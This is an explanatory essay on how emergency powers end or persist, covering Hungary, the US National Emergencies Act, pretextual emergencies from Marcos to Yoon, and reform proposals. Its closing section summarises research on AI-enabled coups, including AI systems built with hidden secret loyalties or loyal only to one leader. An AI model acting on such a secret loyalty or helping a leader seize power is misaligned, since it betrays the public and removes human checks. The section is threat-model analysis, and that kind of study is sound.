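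Many critics feared that Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, would rule by decree indefinitely. But on 16 June 2020 parliament voted 192 to 0 to call for an end to the state of danger, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. The government ended it two days later, and parliament's permission and more than 150 decrees lapsed with it.

The same parliament passed a transitional law of more than 400 sections. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2022), a human rights group, found that this law copied the broad decree power almost word for word into the permanent disaster statute, so the power would apply automatically in any future state of danger. The law also expanded a lesser emergency, the "state of medical crisis", which the government could keep extending without parliament's approval. Decrees issued under a state of medical crisis could not, in principle, override acts of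 parliament.

The government declared a second state of danger in November 2020. This time parliament's permission to prolong decrees expired after 90 days. On the day it expired, the government ended the second state of danger, began a third and brought 70 decrees back into force. Parliament then extended its permission repeatedly until the end of May 2022. A few days before that date, the government declared a new state of danger over the war in Ukraine. The successive emergencies with time limits lasted five and a half years in all, compared with less than three months for the open-ended law of March 2020.

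Under later rules, parliament could prolong a state of danger for up to 180 days at a time by a two-thirds vote. Orbán's party had the votes, so the limit did not restrain him. The government issued more than a thousand emergency decrees between March 2020 and spring 2026, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026). Many had no clear connection to the virus or the war. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) describes one that gave the justice minister access to the files of a human-trafficking investigation. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) describes another that in February 2026 ended lawsuits by Budapest and other local governments over a levy they had to pay the state.

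The Constitutional Court did not stop this. In 2025 it considered 24 challenges to emergency measures and decided none on the merits. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped 15 because the government had already repealed the challenged measures.

Hungarian voters ended the emergency indirectly in the election of 12 April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats. The state of danger was due to expire on 13 May, along with at least 160 decrees. Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend it to 31 May so that his ministers could sort through the decrees. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that the government chose not to. The new parliament therefore turned emergency decrees into ordinary law at its first sitting, on 9 May. It set aside the usual procedure and approved the bill by 190 votes to 6, according to XpatLoop's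 *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026). The measures it kept included subsidised fuel prices and a temporary halt to loan repayments for some farmers. Magyar had good reason to avoid a sudden gap in the law, but with four days left before the decrees expired, parliament could not examine each one properly.

Hungary has had no state of danger since 13 May 2026, but it is still under a "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which Orbán's government declared in 2016 and Magyar's government extended in September to 31 December 2026. Human Rights Watch objects in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist. In July, parliament amended the constitution to restore the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction and make other reforms, but none of the changes listed in Wahl's *Hungary* (2026) narrows the power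 to govern by decree. Magyar's party also has the two-thirds majority that made the 180-day limit so weak under Orbán.

### How many countries kept to their limits

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, tracked how governments in 144 countries behaved during the pandemic. Its researchers looked for seven kinds of violation: discriminatory measures, suspension of rights that are protected even in emergencies, abusive enforcement, emergency measures with no time limit, restrictions on the legislature, official disinformation, and restrictions on the media. They graded each by severity and combined the grades into an index.

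For 2020, V-Dem found major violations in nine democracies and moderate ones in 23. It also found major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies. The other 57 of the 144 countries, about 40%, had minor violations or none. About a third of all countries had emergency measures without a time limit. The index records whether a government set a limit, but not whether it gave up its powers on time, so 57 is only a rough estimate of how many countries kept to their limits. Hungary would also have looked better on time limits in 2021 than in April 2020, although its emergency was becoming more permanent.

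Amanda Edgell and colleagues (2021) analysed these data in *Pandemic backsliding* and found no sign that countries with worse violations had fewer deaths from COVID-19. Repressive governments may have hidden some deaths, but that would have made their record look better than it was. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that these violations saved lives. We can infer little from it about lockdowns themselves, because a government could impose a strict lockdown without committing any of the seven violations.

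Bjørnskov and Voigt found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to break their own constitutions during the pandemic. This is consistent with V-Dem's findings, because a government can silence the press without breaking a permissive constitution. Spain is an example of a democracy that broke its own rules. In October 2020, its parliament extended a state of alarm for six months in a single vote, whereas earlier extensions had lasted about two weeks each. The Constitutional Court ruled the six-month extension unconstitutional a year later, but the state of alarm had already expired in May 2021.

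Notices of derogation from the European Convention on Human Rights are a poor guide to how emergency powers ended. Ten of the Council of Europe's 47 members derogated over the pandemic, including Estonia, Georgia, Romania and Serbia, but Britain and Hungary did not. Estonia withdrew its notice after about two months, when its emergency ended, while Georgia kept extending its notice long after its state of emergency had ended.

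### Singapore's contact-tracing data

A government can keep information it collected in an emergency after the emergency ends, and use it for new purposes. Singapore launched a phone app called TraceTogether in March 2020 and later handed out small tokens with the same function. Each device used Bluetooth to record which other devices had been nearby, and deleted the records after 25 days. If someone tested positive, health officials could retrieve that person's records and warn their contacts.

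In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for Singapore's TraceTogether programme, said its data would be used only for contact tracing. The government later announced plans to require the TraceTogether app or token for entry to many public places, and by early January 2021 nearly 80% of residents had one or the other. That month another minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Singapore's criminal procedure code already let them demand almost any evidence, with no exception for TraceTogether. The police had used this power to obtain TraceTogether data once, in a murder case. Balakrishnan said he had not thought of the code when he made his promise.

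In February 2021 Parliament limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape. The limit was narrower than the code had allowed, but much broader than the original promise. The government wound the system down in early 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for the records from the murder case.

Australia avoided this problem with its national app. In May 2020 its parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the app's data for anything except contact tracing and a few related purposes. The state of Western Australia had no such rule for its separate check-in app, and police obtained the records in criminal investigations before the state banned the practice in June 2021. Singapore's deletion rule worked well because not much old data remained for anyone to misuse. The minister's promise failed because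 an existing law overrode it, and only another law could have prevented that.

### Why these powers were easier to end

Public health data was one of the things that helped governments give up their pandemic powers. Health agencies published infections, hospital admissions and deaths, often every day, so people could see the danger rise and fall. In a security emergency the evidence is usually secret, and officials can argue that a year without an attack proves their powers are working.

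The restrictions also burdened an unusually large share of the population. Lockdowns closed the businesses and schools of people who voted for the government, whereas the detention law in the Belmarsh case applied only to foreigners. The American record supports this explanation. Stay-at-home orders, which affected nearly everyone, had mostly ended by summer 2020, and the last statewide indoor mask rule ended in March 2022. The expulsion of migrants, who could not vote, continued for more than a year after that.

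The third was the vaccine, which gave governments a point when they could credibly say the danger had changed. Falling case counts alone would not have been enough. Omicron, the variant that spread in late 2021, drove infections in Britain to a record high, but ministers still lifted the last restrictions weeks later because vaccinated people were much less likely to die.

Hungary also had vaccines and published case counts. Its people grew tired of restrictions too, and the government lifted most of them. But it kept the power to issue decrees, which barely affected most voters' daily lives. It justified this by citing the war in Ukraine, an emergency that vaccination could not help end.

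## Emergencies that have no end

The United States entered a state of national emergency on 9 March 1933, during a banking crisis, and was still in one 40 years later. Few people in Washington knew how much power this gave the president. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, Congress began to find out in 1973, after President Richard Nixon threatened to pay for military operations in Cambodia under a forgotten Civil War law. Nobody had a complete list of emergency laws, so a Senate committee searched the federal statutes for words such as "invasion" and "insurrection", using the only searchable copy, which was at an Air Force facility in Colorado.

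The committee's working paper (Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes*, 1973) listed four emergencies in force. Roosevelt's dated from the banking crisis and Harry Truman's from the Korean War. Nixon had declared one over a postal strike in 1970 and another over a monetary crisis in 1971. The four emergencies together activated 470 provisions of law that let a president seize property, control transport and communications, and restrict travel. The committee thought this was enough power "to rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes".

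### The National Emergencies Act

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that rested on the four old emergencies and set rules for new ones. The president must formally declare an emergency and name the statutes he intends to use, as the Congressional Research Service (2007) explains. The emergency expires after a year unless he renews it, and each chamber of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending it. The act does not define an emergency.

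The main check was a "legislative veto", which let a majority in both chambers end an emergency at any time without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that legislative vetoes were unconstitutional because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply, and ending an emergency now takes a resolution that the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. In an interview with KTTZ (2025), Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, agreed that the Court had destroyed the check on the president's emergency power while leaving the power itself in place.

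Congress tested the new procedure in 2019, when President Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. It voted twice to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions, according to POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. Congress has ended only one emergency, over COVID-19, and it needed President Joe Biden's signature. It has almost never held the six-monthly votes.

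The oldest emergency still in force concerns Iran. President Jimmy Carter declared it on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants took Americans hostage at the embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), a notice dated 3 November, extends it for another year because relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the two countries are still carrying out their January 1981 agreements. Neither reason describes a sudden danger, and the first could remain true for another half-century. A separate emergency over Iran dates from 1995, and Trump renewed it in March.

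The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between 1979 and 24 June 2026. At least 47 were still in force on that date, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. The number in force has grown from 34 in October 2019 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

Emergency rule is less severe for most Americans than the total suggests. All but three of the 34 emergencies in 2019 rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which presidents use mainly to freeze the property of foreign governments and individuals. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) finds that presidents made only five declarations of other kinds before 2019, all in response to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. But this restraint was voluntary. *One Emergency After Another*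 (Diamond, 2026) notes that a declaration unlocks nearly 100 provisions with no meaningful conditions of their own, and that courts often refuse to review whether an emergency exists.

### The tariff ruling

On 2 April 2025 Trump declared an emergency over the country's "large and persistent" trade deficits in goods. He then used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner. The act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but the United States had run a deficit in goods every year since the 1970s. The government argued that courts could not examine whether the threat was real. The Preamble reports that an appeals judge replied, "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?"

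The Supreme Court struck the tariffs down on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, without answering the judge's question. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, and Chief Justice John Roberts held that this does not include taxing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) sets out his reasons. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The other powers in the clause, such as those to "block" and "prohibit", do not raise revenue. The clause also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

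Three of the six justices in the majority, including Roberts, also relied on the "major questions doctrine", under which officials need clear permission from Congress before they claim a power of vast economic or political importance. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the law's words was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, argued that tariffs are a normal way to regulate imports, and that a court had read the same words that way in 1975, two years before Congress reused them in IEEPA.

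The ruling left most of the emergency system as it was. The Court did not decide whether a deficit that had lasted for decades could be an emergency, and it did not address refunds or tariffs under other laws. Trump renewed the declaration on 24 March, about a month after losing the case. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* points out that presidents may still be able to use IEEPA for embargoes and quotas, which could damage trade more than a tariff.

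Trump soon announced new tariffs under a 1974 trade law that limits them to 15% and 150 days. His lawyers had told a court that this law had no obvious application to trade deficits. Even so, the change had some value, because the new tariffs had a maximum rate and an end date.

### Israel, Egypt and France

Israel declared a state of emergency on 19 May 1948, five days after independence, while it was at war with its neighbours. The emergency had no end date until a law passed in 1992 limited each declaration to a year. Parliament has kept renewing it. Israel has faced wars throughout this period, but the emergency also continues because other laws depend on it. A 1979 law that lets the government detain people without trial applies only during a state of emergency, as does a 1957 law on the supply of goods and services. A civil rights group asked the Supreme Court to end the emergency in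 1999. The Court dismissed the case in 2012, noting that the government was gradually rewriting the laws that relied on the emergency.

In Egypt the emergency mostly protected the ruler. Hosni Mubarak became president after Islamist soldiers murdered Anwar Sadat in October 1981, and he governed under emergency law for all of his nearly 30 years in office. The police could hold people without charge, and special courts could try civilians. Parliament, which his party controlled, renewed the emergency for two or three years at a time. It expired in May 2012, more than a year after he left office.

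Egypt's 2014 constitution limits an emergency to three months, with one extension. From 2017 to 2021, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government avoided this limit by letting each emergency lapse after six months and declaring another within days, much as Hungary's government did during the pandemic. Days after Sisi ended the last emergency, parliament added some of the powers to the ordinary law on terrorism.

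France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks lasted just under two years, until 1 November 2017. Under the law that replaced it, officials could still search homes, close places of worship, set up security zones and restrict the movements of people they thought dangerous. The new law was milder in some respects. Police needed a judge's permission to search a home, and officials could confine a suspect to a town but no longer to a house. Parliament set these powers to expire in December 2020, then extended them, and made them permanent in July 2021. French officials today have powers they lacked before the attacks, so France looks like a success only if we count declared emergencies alone.

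### Why emergencies last

Many emergencies have no measurable end. The public could follow COVID-19 in daily figures, but no statistic shows when relations with Iran have become normal. Even a measurable danger needs a threshold for ending the emergency. The government publishes the trade deficit every month, but Trump did not specify in his declaration how small it must become.

Renewing an emergency also takes little effort. The Iran notice is barely a page long, and Trump renewed an emergency over energy supplies in January 2026 without further explanation, as Diamond reports. Ending an emergency is riskier for a politician. A president who ended the Iran emergency would look weak to some voters, and opponents would blame him for any later attack. Almost nobody would thank him, because the people whose assets the government has frozen cannot vote in American elections.

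Once a president declares an emergency, agencies build their work around the powers it provides. When the main law on export controls expired in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the regulations in force. Congress replaced most of that law in 2018, but presidents kept renewing the emergency. An old declaration can also support new policies. President Barack Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and Biden's 2023 order on AI drew partly on it. The longer officials rely on an emergency, the more disruptive it becomes to end it, even if the original danger has passed.

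In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the best-known general account of this process, the economist Robert Higgs argued that American government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would otherwise have been. He called this the ratchet. It works partly through the laws and agencies that outlast the crisis and partly through public opinion, because people who have lived with a power come to think it normal. Higgs cared more about the range of things government may do than about how much it spends.

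The history of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 fits his account very well. After the First World War, Woodrow Wilson gave up his wartime powers and asked Congress to repeal the emergency laws. Congress kept only that act and a food-control measure. In 1933 Roosevelt used the act to close the banks, although its drafters had meant it for wartime, to stop trade with imperial Germany. Congress later based IEEPA on the same act, so the tariffs of 2025 rested on wording derived from it.

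Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who think judges should defer to the executive in emergencies, doubt that there is a general ratchet. They argue that its supporters rarely explain why a power should be harder to remove than to create, and that governments have often given up powers after a crisis. Wilson's conduct, the end of the lockdowns and the National Emergencies Act all support them. At least 38 of the 91 emergencies in the Brennan Center's list had ended by June 2026, although new ones replaced some of them. Government also grew a great deal in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, so crises cannot be the only reason governments grow. The ratchet seems to describe some laws well, particularly those most voters never notice, but it does not mean that every emergency power will last.

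### Sunset clauses

The National Emergencies Act already has the obvious remedy, a yearly sunset clause, but it fails because the president who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. The clause does work when officials forget or lose interest. An emergency over swine flu in 2009 appears to have lapsed because nobody renewed it.

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set new end dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records, and extended both several times.

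In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency had used the business-records power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the power came up for renewal two years later, the Senate missed the deadline and it lapsed for about a day. Congress then passed a law that banned this kind of bulk collection. Both powers expired in March 2020, and Congress did not renew them, though investigators could still use them in cases that began earlier.

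The sunset did little for years, then mattered a great deal once legislators had new information and reformers could use the deadline to bargain. Without Snowden's disclosure, members of Congress would probably have renewed the power again, as they have done more than 50 times with the Defense Production Act. Sunsets therefore work much better if, before each vote, officials must publish how they have used the power.

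Several reformers want to apply the same idea to national emergencies. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a declaration would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The president would need a majority in both chambers to continue an emergency, whereas today he needs only a third of one chamber. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. A 2019 Senate bill exempted emergencies under IEEPA, which would have left nearly all of them untouched. The law professor Ilya Somin complains in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) that presidents have tried to turn these powers into "blank checks". EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that Somin and the legal scholar Joshua Braver propose short deadlines, approval by Congress and closer review by courts. Any such law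 would need either the signature of a president willing to give up power or enough votes to override his veto.

### Rising majorities

Ackerman, whose "emergency constitution" is the most developed proposal of this kind, thinks a simple majority is too easy to obtain. He would let a president act alone for a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. In a chamber of 100, 41 members could end the emergency at the 60% threshold and 21 at the 80% threshold, without having to prove that the danger had passed.

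The votes on the Patriot Act suggest how this might work, although that act was ordinary legislation. In October 2001 it passed the House by 357 votes to 66, or 84%, and the Senate by 98 to 1, so even Ackerman's highest threshold would not have stopped it. In December 2005 the House approved the version that made most of the powers permanent by 251 to 174, or 59%, which would have failed a 60% threshold. Requiring rising majorities would do little while people are frightened, but it could make a large difference a few years later.

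One objection is that if a minority of 21 senators can end an emergency during a real war, they can demand almost anything in exchange for their votes. Ackerman would accept this risk because he thinks a lasting emergency does more harm, and because a legislature can still pass ordinary laws by a simple majority. But France shows how easily a majority can move emergency powers into ordinary law. A government could also declare a new emergency after each attack and start again at the lowest threshold.

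The legal scholar David Cole objected to the powers Ackerman would allow during the emergency, which included detaining people for up to 45 days without the usual evidence. Requiring an 80% vote protects a minority of legislators, but not an unpopular group that no legislator supports. For people in such a group, a court that can order their release matters more than the size of the vote.

### When the danger is permanent

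All these remedies rest on the assumption that an emergency ought to end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a harder case in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would do it, and nobody could undo the invention.

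Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things almost everyone opposes, or cooperate to solve global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Leaving this condition might require far more effective policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom illustrates the extreme case with a device that everyone would wear. Computers would check the video and sound it sent, and officials would review anything that looked suspicious.

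Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false. If it is true, it gives a reason for mass surveillance and world government, but he thinks other reasons may outweigh it, because mass surveillance could entrench a tyranny and a world government could go badly wrong. He thinks societies could meanwhile slow the most dangerous research and speed up work on defences.

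Critics doubt that such powers are safer than the dangers they are meant to avert. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government would make totalitarianism more durable, because no freer country would remain to compete with it or take in its refugees. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for building technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software, so that safety would depend less on central control. Such technologies would help against many dangers, but perhaps not one as severe as Bostrom's cheap nuclear bomb.

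The hypothesis is also very hard to refute. A century of harmless inventions would not disprove it, because the next invention might be the black ball. A government that used the hypothesis to justify emergency powers would therefore never have to give them up.

If the capability never goes away, the emergency has to end some other way, such as through a working defence, as vaccines were for COVID-19, or a permanent law that the legislature has debated in the ordinary way. For nuclear weapons, the United States passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved control from the army's wartime project to a civilian commission. The pause on advanced AI in Sanders and Casar's bill would likewise give way to permanent rules.

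A law can be severe even if it was debated. Under a rule that dates from the 1946 act and is still in force, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never worked for the government.

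## False and exaggerated emergencies

Leaders gain power by declaring an emergency, so some declare one without good reason. An emergency is pretextual if a leader declares it mainly to gain power. The leader may invent or stage the danger, exploit a real event that called for a much smaller response, or overstate a real danger. Investigators can sometimes expose a staged attack. The other two kinds of pretext are harder to expose because part of the leader's story is true.

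### The attack on Enrile's car

In 1972 Ferdinand Marcos was in his second term as president of the Philippines, and the constitution did not allow him a third. The government said that on the evening of 22 September, gunmen in Manila fired at the car of his defence secretary, Juan Ponce Enrile, who was riding in a different car and was unhurt. According to the fact-checking group VERA Files, Marcos wrote in his diary that the attack "makes the martial law proclamation a necessity". He announced martial law on television the next day and stayed in power until 1986.

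Enrile later gave two accounts of the attack. In February 1986, after turning against Marcos, he told reporters that it had been staged. In his 2012 memoir he said it was real and blamed his political enemies for the story that it was staged. But the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *True or false* found several journalists who said he had also admitted to them in interviews that it was staged. A neighbour quoted by the news site Rappler went outside after the shooting and saw an empty car riddled with bullets, with no blood. This is consistent with either a staged attack or a real one whose targets had left in another car. According to a Philippine Senate press release, a police team investigated under Marcos's successor and concluded that the ambush was faked.

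Enrile argued that he had no need to fake the attack because martial law was already "an irreversible fact" that evening. The proclamation is dated 21 September, the day before the attack, although GMA News' *Proclamation 1081 placing the Philippines under Martial Law* notes that some sources think Marcos signed it on the 17th or the 22nd. If Enrile is right, the attack can't have been the reason for martial law, even if it was real. Marcos nevertheless called it "the last straw", according to the Inquirer's *September 1972*. The evidence that he used the attack as a pretext is therefore stronger than the evidence that anyone staged it.

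### The Reichstag fire and the Turkish coup attempt

The Reichstag building in Berlin burned on the night of 27 February 1933, four weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor and six days before an election. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch communist, at the scene. Hitler's government said the fire was the signal for a communist uprising. A German court later convicted van der Lubbe but acquitted the four communists on trial with him. Most historians think he acted alone, though some still suspect the Nazis.

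Hindenburg signed an emergency decree the next day. It suspended the seven rights listed in Article 48 until further notice and let the national government take over the powers of the German states. The police arrested thousands of communists, often without charge. Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February, so it could not demand the decree's repeal. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

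On 23 March the new Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority. The 81 communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the chamber. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it. It would have passed even if the communists had voted against it, because 444 was more than two-thirds of all 647 seats. The Catholic Centre Party had enough votes to block the act, but voted for it after Hitler made promises that he did not keep. Under a sunset clause, the act was due to expire in April 1937, but by then the Reichstag contained only Nazis and their invited guests, who renewed it.

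Turkey's emergency of 2016 also followed a real event. On 15 July part of the army tried to overthrow the government, and about 250 people died resisting the coup. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency five days later. Few people would deny that an attempted coup justifies emergency powers, but the government used them against far more people than the plotters. By early 2019 it had jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). During the emergency, voters narrowly approved a new constitution that gave the president much more power. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, a study of five countries, notes that the campaign took place under restrictions on political activity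 and public debate.

### India in 1975

On 12 June 1975 an Indian court found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law in 1971, and barred her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her remain prime minister while she appealed, but did not let her vote in parliament. On 25 June the opposition leader Jayaprakash Narayan told a large rally in Delhi that the police and army should not obey illegal orders. That night the president declared an emergency at Gandhi's request, citing "internal disturbance". Her cabinet learned of it the next morning.

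India did have serious problems when Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975. Prices had risen steeply, rail workers had held a national strike the year before, and protests had helped bring down a state government. But an emergency declared over the 1971 war with Pakistan was still in force and already gave her wide powers. The Shah Commission, which investigated after she left office, found no official reports warning of a general breakdown of order. Her opponents had set up the commission, so it was not neutral, but it could read police and intelligence files from the time.

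Indira Gandhi's government detained more than 100,000 people without trial and censored the press. Parliament amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the emergency declaration, and changed election law in ways that removed the grounds for her conviction. She called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost. The next parliament replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency, required the cabinet's written advice, and restored judicial review. These changes made it harder to justify an emergency by exaggerating a threat. A protest march, for example, is much harder to present as an armed rebellion than as an internal disturbance.

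### South Korea's six hours of martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in a televised address. He said he had to protect the country from North Korean communists and from "anti-state forces" at home. He also complained about the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly and had impeached his officials and cut his budget. The army banned political activity, and soldiers went to the Assembly and the election commission.

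The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. Within about two and a half hours, 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, had got into the chamber, some by climbing fences, and all of them voted to end it. The cabinet lifted martial law before dawn, about six hours after Yoon declared it.

The Israel Democracy Institute attributes the failure to the crowds that gathered quickly, the efforts of parliamentary staff, and hesitation among the security forces. The legal rule also mattered because it gave those people a clear goal, which was to get 151 members into a room and keep the soldiers out until they had voted. Germany had no sitting parliament to protect in 1933. Yoon's claim was also easy to judge, since anyone in Seoul could see that no war or uprising was under way.

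The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, finding that his decree lacked legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedure (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). He had called 11 cabinet members to his office on the night of the decree, but several testified that he simply told them what he had decided.

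In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He maintains that the decree was a legitimate use of presidential authority, and the verdict in his appeal is due on 26 January 2027, according to Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026). A separate seven-year sentence became final in July. It covers his treatment of the cabinet, a false document he made to hide the lapse, and his use of bodyguards to resist arrest.

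On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut another of Yoon's sentences from 30 years to 23. The court found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports. North Korea protested the flights, which took place around October 2024, but did not attack, so Yoon declared martial law without the crisis he had tried to create. Provoking North Korea was more dangerous than faking an attack because it could have started a war.

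Other leaders may face the same temptation. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which covers democracies since 1816, finds that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to stir up conflict. To test whether these powers cause conflict, it uses differences in how specific constitutions are. This works only if a constitution's specificity is connected with conflict solely through emergency powers, which is hard to prove.

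The courts have also had to decide how far responsibility extends beyond the president. In November the Supreme Court overturned the 15-year sentence of Han Duck-soo, the former prime minister, and ordered a retrial. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that pressing ministers to sign the decree after Yoon announced it counted as taking part in the insurrection, but that helping to summon them beforehand, to make it look as if the cabinet had deliberated, did not.

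### Whether emergencies cause democracies to decline

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the yearly chance of decline were 4% without an emergency, for example, it would be 7% with one.

Lührmann and Rooney measure democratic decline using V-Dem's expert ratings of each country's institutions. Describing an earlier version of the work, they said that the ratings showed 54 substantial declines or breakdowns, and that they had accounted for other factors such as economic development and inequality. When a decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86% of cases.

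The finding may not mean that emergencies cause decline. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts and the press may declare an emergency as part of that plan. A rebellion or an economic collapse could damage a democracy and also lead its government to declare an emergency. In the earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged part of this problem, calling emergencies a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy as well as something that may speed its decay. They put the increase at 59% in that version, so the size of the estimate also depends on choices of data and method.

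The Israel Democracy Institute's study selected five countries where democracy had already declined, so it can describe how leaders used emergencies but not how often emergencies end harmlessly. It acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down.

### How many declarations are true

When real dangers are rare, most emergency declarations can be false even if most leaders are honest. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the danger is real in 5 of 100 situations, and leaders declare an emergency in all 5. In the other 95, one leader in ten declares an emergency anyway, which adds 9.5 false declarations on average. Only about a third of the declarations (5 of 14.5) are true.

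Now suppose an outside body can overturn a declaration. The result depends on how well it tells true declarations from false ones.

| Outside check | True declarations left | False declarations left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| Stops 20% of false ones | 5 | 7.6 | 40% |
| Stops 80% of false ones and 10% of true ones | 4.5 | 1.9 | 70% |
| The same, and half of the dishonest leaders no longer try | 4.5 | 0.95 | 83% |

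If parliament is friendly to the government and rejects only one false declaration in five, it barely helps. A good check helps much more, especially if the prospect of failure and prison discourages leaders from making false declarations. But a good check also stops one true declaration in ten. In this example, it prevents about 15 false declarations for every real danger it leaves unanswered. That trade-off is worthwhile for riots and strikes, but not if the unanswered danger could kill most of the population. Reviewing a declaration a few days after it takes effect would reduce the risk of leaving a real danger unanswered.

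The rarer real dangers are, the smaller the share of emergency declarations that are true. If only one apparent danger in 100 were real, about 9% of declarations would be true without a check. A check that stopped 80% of false declarations and 10% of true ones would raise that share to 31%.

Nobody has measured how many emergency declarations are false. Bjørnskov and colleagues judged about one in seven to be unlawful, but a government can lie about the danger while following every rule, or break a rule in a real emergency. They also found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. Perhaps governments skip that step, in which case requiring it does little to restrain them.

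### Checking an AI emergency

An emergency declared over AI could give a leader both an excuse to seize power and the means to do it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. It identifies three ways such systems would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace human staff with AI that is loyal only to them, someone could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

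Yoon's failure shows why soldiers' loyalty matters. He needed them to empty the Assembly, and some hesitated. If machines that obeyed only the president had done the work, the crowd and the parliamentary staff might have made no difference. That would require far more capable robots than any army has now. The president would also have to control them reliably; losing control of the AI would be a different catastrophe.

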